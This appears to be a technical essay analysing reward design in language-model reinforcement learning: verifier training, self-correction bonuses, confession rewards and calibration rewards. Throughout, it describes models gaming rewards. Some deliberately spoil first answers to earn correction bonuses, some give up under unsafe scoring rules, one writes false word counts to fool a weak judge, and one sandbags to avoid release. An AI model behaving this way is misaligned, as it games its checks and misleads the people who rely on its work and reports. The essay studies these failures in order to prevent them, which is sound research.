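The name "Safe Bet" suggests that an unsure verifier does best by giving a middling rating. Under V1's reward this isn't so, even without the threshold. Suppose that a program is right with probability *q*, given everything the verifier can tell about it. Without the threshold, a rating of *v* earns on average

*q* · *v* + (1 − *q*) · (1 − *v*) = (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1) · *v*.

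This is a straight line in *v*, so the best rating is 1 if *q* is above one half and 0 if it is below. If *q* is 0.7, for example, a rating of 1 earns 0.7, while a rating of 0.5 earns 0.5, as it does for any *q*. All ratings earn the same when the program is equally likely to be right or wrong.

Singh and colleagues describe a verifier stuck at 0.5 as "never very wrong, never informative". That is true, but it concerns how much the reward varies, whereas the update aims to raise the average reward. Their explanation would fit a squared penalty. With a reward of 1 − (*v* − *y*)², a verifier facing even odds would earn 0.75 by answering 0.5 and only 0.5 by answering 0 or 1. (Training with proper scoring rules uses penalties of this kind on purpose, to reward honest confidence.)

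The collapse may still be real, because a verifier that can barely tell right from wrong gains little reward by moving its ratings away from 0.5. If *q* is 0.55, raising a rating from 0.5 to 1 increases the average reward from 0.50 to 0.55, which is small compared with the random variation in individual rewards. Once every rating is 0.5, all the rewards are equal and the verifier stops learning.

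With the threshold, a rating of 0.5 earns nothing, while a rating of 1 still earns 0.55. The best rating is the same as before, but the model has a much stronger reason to give it. The drawback is that the ratings are no longer useful as expressions of doubt, because the model earns nothing for saying it is unsure.

It is harder to explain why a bad verifier would ruin the solver. Singh and colleagues say in their slides that removing the threshold "collapses solution-generation performance, not just verification", but give no figures. The verification reward is not applied to the attempts, so if removing the threshold caused the decline, it must have done so through the weights the two roles share. The model might have learned to skip its reasoning when judging, since a constant 0.5 requires none, and then started skipping it when solving. This is speculative, but the judging-only models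 in the study by Chen and colleagues wrote short solutions, which shows that habits learned in judging can carry over to solving. If something similar happened here, rewarding the two roles separately removed the incentive to fail but did not fully protect the solver.

### Can an empty program pay?

V1 credits solving and checking separately, so an empty program is treated like the blank page in the earlier example. Training makes the empty program less likely if another attempt is right, and the reward for rejecting it reinforces only the verdict. The training procedure that V1 describes therefore does not imply an incentive to write empty programs.

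It does follow from the objective, if one takes the formula literally. J_PairVerif depends on the shared weights in two ways, because the same model writes the verdicts and the attempts that they judge. To simplify, take a verdict *u* on a single attempt *s*, with reward *r*, and let π be the probability that the model assigns to a text. The full gradient, which is the direction of change that would raise the verification reward fastest, has two parts:

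E[*r* · ∇ log π(*u* | *s*)] + E[*r* · ∇ log π(*s*)].

The first part makes rewarded verdicts more likely. The second makes attempts more likely if they lead to accurate verdicts, and an empty program does very well by that measure. Joint credit includes both parts, while separate credit leaves out the second by treating the attempt as fixed text. So a model that wrote only easily judged programs could score well on J_PairVerif, but updates with separate credit would not push it toward writing them.

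If the solver really did decline towards empty programs, something else must have contributed. There are several candidates.

V1 gives an empty program the same reward of 0 as a serious but wrong one. When all four attempts at a problem fail, the solver's reward therefore does not favour serious attempts over empty ones. At a 10% success rate, this happens on 66% of problems. On those problems, the solver's reward would not counteract any side effect of the verifier's training on the solver. RISE and GRPO-Verif penalise missing answers more heavily than wrong ones, which may be part of why neither reports such a problem.

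If a model solves 10% of its problems and trains on random pairs of attempts, 81% of the pairs contain two wrong programs. A verifier that rejects every program then earns an average reward of 0.90 without reading any of them. It could learn to give this uninformative answer without thinking, which could affect the solver in the same way as a constant rating of 0.5.

V1's baseline adds noise because V1 samples one verdict for each pair and subtracts the average reward across different pairs. An accurate verdict on two empty programs therefore gets a positive advantage because other pairs are harder, even though the model had nothing to learn from it. These updates cancel out over many samples, but each one reinforces the wording and length of the verdict the model happened to produce. RISE's critic can largely avoid this by predicting that the verdict will be right. V1 does not divide by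 the standard deviation, which could otherwise be another source of distortion.

In the same project, the model at one stage filled its programs with so many comments that it ran out of space, earned no reward, and stopped learning. The researchers fixed this by adding a sentence to the prompt telling it to keep its thinking out of the code. During a failure like this, a verifier that trained on pairs of wrong programs would earn more reward as the programs became easier to reject. From the reward curves alone, it would look as if the solver were failing in order to help the verifier, even though the solver's failure came first.

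The pairing rule could help with the second and third of these by removing the easiest pairs. It also changes the reward a verifier can get without reading the programs. The next table shows the average reward for giving every pair the same extreme ratings, assuming that each attempt is equally likely to be right and that all permitted pairs are equally common.

| Share of attempts that are right | Approve both, all pairs | Reject both, all pairs | Approve both, pairing rule | Reject both, pairing rule |
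|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

Under the pairing rule, a verifier that rejects everything never earns more than half the possible reward, while one that approves everything always does. If a share *p* of attempts is right, approving everything earns 1/(2 − *p*), which also beats a constant rating of 0.5, with or without the threshold. The rule therefore makes approving everything more attractive, especially once the solver is good and many pairs contain two right programs. When the solver succeeds 70% of the time, a verifier with 75% accuracy would earn slightly more by approving everything. Using only pairs with one right and one wrong program could counter this, because both constant verdicts would then earn exactly 0.5.

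Under joint credit, an empty program could still earn a reward when paired with a correct one, so the rule would have the same weakness as the group filter considered for LongCat.

Singh and colleagues call both remedies necessary, but they mention evidence only for the threshold. They do not report a run without the pairing rule or say how often the solver produced empty programs. The result for their pointwise version, V1-PointRL, hints that the pairing rule may be unnecessary. Its description includes the threshold but no filter to exclude wrong attempts. If it had no such filter, it trained on many easy rejections, yet its solve rate on CodeContests was still roughly 3 points higher than that of the baseline trained only on solving. However, this comparison could miss a later decline, because the researchers chose each model's checkpoint by its validation accuracy.

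A direct test would be to run V1-PairRL twice without the pairing rule, once with the solver and verifier sharing weights and once with separate weights, and count the empty programs at each step. If empty programs became common only with shared weights, the verifier's training would be the cause. If they became common in both runs, the cause would be how V1 trains the solver.

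## Self-correction bonuses: spoiling the first answer on purpose

Researchers have seen deliberate failure more directly in self-correction training than in the Empty Solution Loop. In this training, the model answers each question twice, and the second answer takes the place of the verdict. If the model earns a bonus for improving on its first answer, it can collect it by making the first answer worse.

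### SCoRe's bonus for progress

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduced SCoRe, a method in which a model solves a problem, is told that its solution might contain an error, and solves the problem again. The model gets the same instruction whether or not its first answer was right. When the researchers rewarded the model only for getting the second answer right, both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow. The model had learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it.

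To discourage this, they added a bonus of α · (*r*₂ − *r*₁) to the reward for the second answer. Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong, and α is 10. The table shows the total reward for a rollout.

| First answer, then second | Reward for the two answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Right, then right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
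| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α in total, and two right answers earn 2. Spoiling the first answer therefore raises the total whenever α is above 1, the range Kumar and colleagues recommend.

SCoRe avoids this problem by giving each answer only its own immediate reward, which we call separate credit. The bonus reinforces the second answer, and the first earns *r*₁ alone, so a right first answer always earns more than a wrong one.

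The researchers also tried adding 80% of the second answer's reward to the first answer's, with α set to 1. The first answer's tokens then got 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 if both answers were right and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 if only the second was, so spoiling the first answer still gave a lower reward. The model went back to repeating its first answer. With α at 10, the same rule would have given 1.8 for two right answers and 8.8 for a spoiled first answer followed by a right one.

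Separate credit also changes what the bonus does. By the time the model writes its second answer, *r*₁ is fixed. Subtracting it lowers the reward of every possible second answer equally, so on average it has no effect on the update. That leaves a reward of 11 for a right second answer, so the bonus for progress works much like a heavier weight on the second answer.

Before this stage, SCoRe runs one that rewards only the second answer. A penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. This penalty is 10 times as heavy as the ordinary one in mathematics and 25 times as heavy in programming. Kumar and colleagues use it to break the habit of repeating the first answer, but it also limits how much worse the first answer can get.

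On MATH problems, SCoRe brought Gemini 1.5 Flash to 60.0% on first answers and 64.4% on second answers. Without the bonus, the figures were 60.0% and 62.6%, and without the first stage they were 59.2% and 61.4%. First answers were as accurate with the bonus as without it, so these results show no sign of spoiling. Most of the gain in self-correction came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which the original model did on 15.8% of the problems and the SCoRe-trained model on 1.4%. The share of problems where the model fixed an error rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

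### Right reasoning, wrong answer

Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, ran into the problem that SCoRe's credit rule avoids. They worked with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters that takes both images and text. It writes both answers in one output: reasoning and a first answer, then a marker, then new reasoning and a second answer. When the researchers rewarded only the second answer, accuracy was nearly the same before and after the marker. They then tried a reward that favours corrections:

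| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −0.25 |

After about 200 training steps, the model started to spoil its first answers. In the example in Ding and colleagues' appendix, a multiple-choice question gives the ratio of AB to AC as 2 to 5 and the length of AC as 25, and asks for the length of AB. In its reasoning, the model calculates 10, checks the ratio and concludes that option B is correct, but it then gives D as its first answer. After the marker, it solves the problem again in much the same way and answers B, which earns the full reward of 1. Answering B both times would have earned 0.75.

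Ding and colleagues report that this behaviour made training unstable and eventually weakened the model's reasoning in general. They do not say how many first answers the model spoiled, so the evidence is limited to training curves and one example. But the example is unusually clear, because the model wrote the right option just before giving the wrong answer. When a model writes an empty program, it is hard to tell whether it could have done better.

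All four rewards in the table fit the formula *r*₂ − 0.25 · *r*₁, so a right first answer lowers the reward by 0.25 whatever the second answer is. This penalty only discourages right first answers. It does not strengthen the incentive to correct wrong ones, because a right second answer earns 1 more than a wrong one whether or not the first answer was right. Both answers belong to one rollout with one advantage, so the penalty affects the tokens of the first answer.

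Ding and colleagues attribute the reward to *SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025), but the version printed there creates a different incentive. Apart from terms for format and length, it gives 0.5 for a right first answer. It then adds 0.5 if the model corrects a wrong answer or 0.25 if it keeps a right one, and subtracts 0.25 if it ruins a right one. Two right answers score 0.75 and a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 0.5, so a model that spoils its first answer loses 0.25. If the initial 0.5 is given for a right second answer instead, the rewards exactly match the table that Ding and colleagues tested, and spoiling the first answer gains 0.25.

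### When spoiling pays

A model that could answer correctly both times has no incentive to spoil its first answer if two right answers earn at least as much as a wrong answer followed by a right one. If the reward has the form *a* · *r*₂ + *b* · *r*₁, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores for the first and second answers, this means *b* must not be negative.

Real models are less certain of their second answers. Let *k* be the chance that the second answer is right after a right first answer, and *c* the chance that it is right after a spoiled one. With the reward that Ding and colleagues tested, a model that answers correctly the first time earns *k* − 0.25 on average, and one that spoils its first answer earns *c*. Spoiling earns a higher average reward unless it lowers the chance of a right final answer by at least 25 percentage points. The reward can therefore favour a policy that gets fewer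 final answers right.

A model that reasons before it answers can have *c* almost as high as *k*. In the geometry example, the solution was already in the text when the model wrote D, and the model only had to repeat it. A model that must commit to an answer without working it out first takes a bigger risk.

This may explain a result from Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write a program and then revise it. The reward, which reinforces both programs, is *r*₂ − *r*₁ + γ · *r*₁, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares of tests passed by the first and second programs. When γ was 0, only the improvement counted, and training often raised the reward by making the first program worse, so they set γ to 0.5. Even then, a perfect first program lowers the reward by 0.5, twice the penalty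 in the Octopus study.

Even so, the first programs were nearly as accurate as those from a version in which training could change only the second program. On MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 45.0% of the problems on the first try, compared with 46.4% for that version. The model kept about 96% of its right programs right but fixed only about 20% of its wrong ones. Spoiling the first program would increase the reward only if the gap between those rates, 76 points, fell below 50. A flaw that the model introduced itself would probably be easier to fix than an ordinary error, so the true gap is likely to be smaller.

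One correction that Cho and colleagues print shows how hard it can be to recognise spoiling. The first program has the right logic but the wrong function name, so it fails every test. The second corrects only the name. The wrong name may well be an ordinary slip, but a model that had learned an easy way to spoil its first answer would write something very similar.

The results in *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) show the effect clearly. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote code to reproduce a chart, received the resulting image or an error message, and revised the code. The reward was the second version's score, between 0 and 1, plus 0.1 if that score was higher than the first version's.

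| Reward | First programs that ran | Charts improved by the revision | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second version only | 91.8% | 3.4% | 83.9 |
| Plus a bonus of 0.1 for improvement | 64.5% | 87.5% | 84.3 |
| Plus the bonus and half the first score | 96.5% | 2.2% | 85.5 |

With the bonus alone, the model wrote very poor first programs and then repaired them. Even a small bonus caused this, because the first program's score earned no reward of its own. The final charts were about as good as before, so a trainer who looked only at final scores and improvement rates would have thought the bonus had worked. But anyone who uses a model's first answer gets worse work when the model spoils it.

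Adding half of the first score stopped the large-scale spoiling, but then the model simply repeated its code in 55.6% of cases. (By the formula, a very slight flaw in the first version would still have paid, because any improvement earned the full 0.1. The model does not seem to have found this.)

Any bonus of this kind has the same problem under joint credit. Designers add the bonus so that correcting a wrong answer earns more than giving the right answer twice, but this also rewards a model for deliberately getting its first answer wrong. A reward that meets the no-gain condition can still favour fixing an error over leaving it, but it cannot encourage a model that already answers correctly to try something else.

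Other bonuses also have side effects. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for any refinement, useful or not, began to refine its answers needlessly.

Tang and colleagues got their best result by dropping the bonus and changing how training credits the first program and its revisions. In the first stage, the model writes one initial program per chart and several revisions of it, and training reinforces only the revisions. The second stage trains both the initial program and the revision on the final score alone. The resulting model improved 12.1% of the charts and reached a final score of 86.0.

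### How Octopus repairs the incentive

Ding and colleagues also changed which tokens the reward reaches, but they kept the reward table. Their method works like this:

1. **Teach the format.** The model first learns from 10,000 examples with two complete answers each. The first answers come from the model itself and the second from a larger one that has seen the solution.
2. **Recombine the answers.** For each problem the model writes eight rollouts. The trainer can attach any of the eight second answers to any of the eight first answers, which gives 64 possible pairs. It keeps the eight original rollouts and adds eight new pairs so that half of the 16 end in a right answer. When it needs more right endings, it prefers those that follow a wrong first answer.
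3. **Mask the first answer.** In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the update ignores the tokens of the first answer and reinforces only the second. A KL penalty also holds the first answer near a reference model.
4. **Unmask it where the signals agree.** In the second stage, the trainer removes the KL penalty and lets the update reach the first answer if both answers are right or both are wrong. It keeps the mask on all other pairs.

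Recombination supplies examples that the model rarely produces. When the researchers encouraged self-correction with a prompt alone, fewer than 1% of rollouts turned a wrong answer into a right one. The trainer can move second answers between pairs because the model writes each one as a complete solution from scratch. If three of eight second answers are right, for instance, the trainer adds five pairs that end in a right answer and three that end in a wrong one, which makes eight of each.

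The mask stops the 0.25 penalty from directly reinforcing wrong first answers. The KL penalty guards against indirect changes through the shared weights, but it may not suit every model. When Cho and colleagues tried SCoRe's version of the KL penalty on a small model, training collapsed. They attribute this to the model's second answers being nearly copies of its first, so that holding the first in place also held back the second.

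Selective unmasking matters because a wrong answer followed by a right one gets the highest reward. If the update covered the whole rollout, it would reinforce the wrong answer along with the correction. This conflict doesn't arise when both answers are right or both are wrong, because both should then be reinforced or both discouraged.

The reward table has this effect because the groups are balanced. When half of the pairs end in a right answer, the average reward lies between 0.25 and 0.5. A pair with two right answers earns 0.75, so its advantage is always positive, and a pair with two wrong answers earns 0, so its advantage is always negative.

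The trainer cannot balance a group in which all the second answers are right. Ding and colleagues fill such groups at random because, they argue, the advantages vanish. They would vanish if the reward depended only on the second answer, but the table also penalises right first answers. Suppose 12 of the 16 pairs have two right answers and the other four start with a wrong one. The average reward is then about 0.81, so the 12 right first answers get a negative advantage while the mask protects the four wrong ones. If the second stage uses the same table, as its description implies, some pressure to spoil the first answer remains on easy problems.

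An earlier method, *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), avoids the issue by rewarding each step for its own correctness. It trains models to alternate between attempting a problem and judging the attempt until they accept a solution. During fine-tuning, a mask excludes the failed attempts, so the model learns from the verdicts and the final correct solution. In one version of the reinforcement learning that follows, each attempt and each verdict receives 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. A failed attempt still receives −1 if the model later corrects it.

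### What the Octopus experiments isolate

The finished model, Octopus-8B, averages 71.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 62.2% for the model it started from. Ordinary training with GSPO reached 70.7% with 16 freshly written rollouts per problem and 66.6% with eight. Octopus writes only eight and takes 0.72 times as long per step as the 16-rollout version. Ding and colleagues also removed parts of the method:

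| Version | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.7% |
| Without the first reinforcement learning stage | 69.8% |
| With random recombination | 68.6% |
| Without recombination | 67.4% |
| Format training only | 63.4% |

Recombination makes the biggest difference, and most of that comes from choosing the pairs carefully. The first stage adds 1.9 points, but removing it takes away both the full mask and the KL penalty, so the test cannot separate their effects. No run removes selective unmasking alone. The experiments show that the full method works well, but not which part prevents spoiling.

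They also provide little direct evidence about spoiling in the repaired model. Ding and colleagues take the widening gap between second-answer and first-answer accuracy during the first stage as a sign that the model is learning to correct itself, but spoiling would widen the gap too. The study does not count how often the reasoning reaches one option and the first answer names another, which would settle whether the model is spoiling its first answers. The high final accuracy does suggest that the instability of the earlier run did not return.

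### Confessions: a report with its own reward

Separate credit can also protect a model's report on its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, another message asks it for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. OpenAI states that this score never influences the reward for the answer.

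Rewarding the confession and the answer separately prevents two shortcuts. If a good confession also reinforced the answer, the model could gain by breaking rules in ways that are easy to report. If an admission reduced the reward for the answer, the model would gain by hiding what it had done. This is an inference from the design, since OpenAI does not report a training run that combined the two rewards.

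In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations that went unreported is higher. If the model had misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations.

OpenAI also trained the model against a deliberately weak judge, which scored both answers and confessions. The tasks asked for sentences of specific lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write a false word count after each sentence, and its answers got worse while the judge rated them higher. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

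Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this happens because telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so faking earns more. Once it has cheated, it can confess by pointing to the trick. As long as the judge accepts an accurate confession more than half the time, confessing earns more than a denial that works half the time.

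The argument is weaker for subtle misconduct. If the judge would notice a hidden trick 2% of the time but misunderstand an accurate account of it 10% of the time, the model gets more reward by omitting the trick and confessing to something minor. The training does not use known labels for what the model did wrong, so the confessions can only be as reliable as the judge's checks.

Confession training also does nothing to discourage the misconduct. Barak and colleagues compare it to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for behaving badly. A model that spoiled its first answers could go on doing so and admit it every time. The admissions would help only if someone read them and fixed the reward. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer accurately about everything its report covers and still miss problems nobody thought to ask about.

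In a follow-up with somewhat improved training, the model reported most kinds of bad behaviour more clearly than before. Confessions seemed to get worse only on a test for sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose because a high score would prevent its release. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to avoid the high score.

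## RLCR: rewarding an answer together with stated confidence

In RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), the model answers a question, states how likely the answer is to be right, and receives a single reward for both. OpenAI, by contrast, rewards confessions separately from answers. With some of the self-correction bonuses, which also gave joint credit, a model could increase its reward by failing on purpose. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLCR's reward gives no such incentive.

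The model writes its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

At full confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. At zero confidence, both earn 0.

### Scoring a stated probability

A *scoring rule* turns a weather forecaster's stated chance of rain and the actual weather into a penalty. The rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty when they state the chance they believe.

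The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 when it rains and 0.49 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 100% would average 0.30, and a forecast of 50% would average 0.25.

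In general, if an event has probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is the cost of misreporting, and it disappears when *q* = *p*. The second is the cost of uncertainty, which even an honest forecaster has to pay. It is highest at even odds and zero when the outcome is certain. (The absolute difference that V1 uses is not a proper rule, which is why it favours ratings of 0 or 1.)

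Unlike a forecaster, who can't change the weather, a model can change its own chance of being right. If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states a confidence of 0, it receives no penalty. Damani and colleagues themselves raise the concern that a model could deliberately fail in this way.

### Why a better answer always pays more

The proof has two steps.

1. **Fix the answer and choose the confidence.** If the answer is right with probability *p*, the correctness term earns *p* on average, whatever the model states. The Brier penalty is lowest at *q* = *p*, so honesty is best.
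2. **Compare answers, each with its honest confidence.** The expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*.

An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a blank answer earns 0. RLCR achieves this without a special rule tying the calibration reward to quality, because the reward for being right is large enough to outweigh the penalty for uncertainty.

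*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this more intuitive by describing the RLCR reward in terms of bets. The model is offered a bet at every threshold *t* between 0 and 1, and it accepts all the bets up to its stated confidence. Each bet pays 1 − *t* if the answer is right and loses *t* if it is wrong. The RLCR reward equals twice the total over all accepted bets. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, a bet at threshold *t* is worth *p* − *t* on average, so an honest model accepts all the favourable bets and no others. A model that fails on purpose with a confidence of 0 accepts none, and an answer that is more likely to be right makes more of the bets favourable.

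### How the guarantee breaks

With other proper scoring rules, a model can earn more by deliberately answering wrongly than by trying to answer correctly. The *logarithmic score*, or log loss, penalises a right answer by −ln *q* and a wrong one by −ln(1 − *q*). If it replaces the Brier term, an answer with honestly stated confidence earns *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) on average. This is negative whenever *p* is below about 0.65, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, still earns 0.

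The Brier score itself becomes unsafe if its weight *w* is too large. The expected reward is *p* − *w* · *p*(1 − *p*), so a blank page earns more whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/*w*. This never happens for weights up to 1, but at a weight of 2 it happens for every *p* below 0.5.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier weight of 2 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberate failure) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
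| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

In the last two columns, the reward falls and then rises as the chance of a correct answer increases. It is lowest at a 27% chance under log loss and at 25% with a Brier weight of 2. On the hardest problems, where the chance is below these points, small improvements lower the reward, so training would push the model towards giving up. On somewhat easier problems, small improvements raise the reward, even where giving up completely would raise it more.

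Damani and colleagues' appendix gives the general condition. Let *S*(*q*, *c*) be the penalty under a proper scoring rule and λ the reward for a right answer. A better answer never earns less if and only if

*S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0) ≤ λ for every *p* from 0 to 1.

In other words, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one stated with the same confidence. To see why, suppose that *p* rises slightly. The honest confidence rises too, but this adjustment hardly affects the reward, because *q* = *p* was already the best choice. What remains is the gap between what right and wrong answers earn at that confidence. (The printed proof has some sign errors, but the condition is correct.)

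For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2*p*, which is never more than 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For log loss, it is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so no finite λ works. Any bounded rule can be made safe, but only with a large enough reward for correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes RLCR with an adjustable weight α on correctness and 1 − α on the Brier term, so α must be at least 0.5 to meet this condition.

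### Testing the unsafe rewards

Damani and colleagues first tried log loss on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With log loss, it learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy fell to 0%, compared with 34.4% with the Brier score.

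The log-loss model showed no such collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. It answered 59.5% correctly, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. However, two thirds of the training questions were missing one or both of the relevant paragraphs, while the test questions always included both. A model that gave up only when evidence was missing could still have done well on the test.

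Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, looked at easy and hard questions separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards, and these are its accuracies on a version of HotpotQA with missing evidence:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
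| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier weight of 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Log loss with a weight of 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

This is the clearest evidence for the theorem. Doubling the Brier weight reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where the formula most favors giving up. By the end of training, models with unsafe rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The last row shows a way to repair log loss. With this smaller weight, a better answer always gets a higher reward as long as the confidence stays above about 0.5%.

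The damage from the unsafe rewards varied by dataset. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, log loss and the doubled Brier term both reduced accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, doubling the Brier term made almost no difference, even on hard problems that the model solved only 32% of the time. That 32% average may combine problems the model nearly always solves with others it nearly always fails, which would leave little to gain from giving up. Or the shortcut may not have emerged during training.

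### Accuracy and calibration in the original experiments

Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B in their main experiments. They measured *expected calibration error* by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. On HotpotQA, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training on correctness. Accuracy was 62.1% for RLCR and 63.0% for ordinary training, a difference well within the margin of error of about 3 points.

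The ordinary model was never trained to state its confidence, so it was an easy baseline to beat on calibration. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, was a tougher comparison, but its calibration error of 0.07 was still higher than RLCR's.

A model could also get a low calibration error by stating its average accuracy every time, but that wouldn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the model trained with RLCR would rate the right answer higher about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the ordinary model.

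On three mathematics benchmarks, RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.10, and ordinary training reached 72.9% with an error of 0.26. Here the classifier matched RLCR's calibration error and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR did as well at this when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples that included detailed analyses of uncertainty.

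This warm-up lowered accuracy on five datasets outside mathematics to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 52.5% for ordinary training. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. This looks a lot like the spoiled first answers in the Octopus study, but the reward doesn't encourage it. When the researchers added a line to the prompt telling the model not to put arbitrary numbers there, accuracy rose to 49.8%. They concluded that most of the loss came from a formatting habit learned in mathematics training.

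### Does calibration cost accuracy?

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model is overconfident, the update that improves calibration works against the one that improves accuracy. To lower its average confidence, the model has to produce fewer of its confident answers, which are also more likely to be right. This does not contradict the theorem, which identifies the best policy but not how training reaches it. The argument also doesn't describe RLCR exactly, because it concerns average confidence and average accuracy on a question. RLCR scores each answer separately, so it never penalises a right answer for being confident.

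Their experiments are harder to dismiss. The table compares them with the original results and with independent runs by He and colleagues.

| Study and model | Test | Ordinary training | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Five mathematics benchmarks | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 only | 40.0% | 32.8% |
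| He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Eight mixed benchmarks | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 only | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-30B | Eight mixed benchmarks | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-30B | AIME 2024 only | 26.9% | 26.3% |

The overall differences are small, but in all three comparisons RLCR did worse on AIME and better on the easier MATH problems, where the 4-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 73.9% with RLCR and 69.7% without it. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this pattern could be due to chance.

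The reward formula suggests a possible reason, though. At a stated confidence of *q*, a right answer earns 2*q* more than a wrong one, whereas in ordinary training the difference is always 1. RLCR gives the model a stronger incentive to be right when its stated confidence is above 0.5, but at a confidence of 0.1 the incentive is only a fifth as strong as usual. As the model learns to state low confidence on hard problems, it also gains less reward from solving them.

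Rounding makes this worse. He et al. observed that their RLCR model stated confidences only in steps of 0.1. For a problem the model solves less than 5% of the time, the best available confidence is then 0. At that confidence, right and wrong answers get the same reward.

Tan and colleagues tested a reward that fits this explanation. It meets the condition for safety, but on hard problems an honest attempt gets only about half as much reward as it does under RLCR. On the easiest group of DeepMath problems, training with this reward led to 33.1% accuracy, compared with 51.1% for RLCR and 53.1% for rewarding correctness alone.

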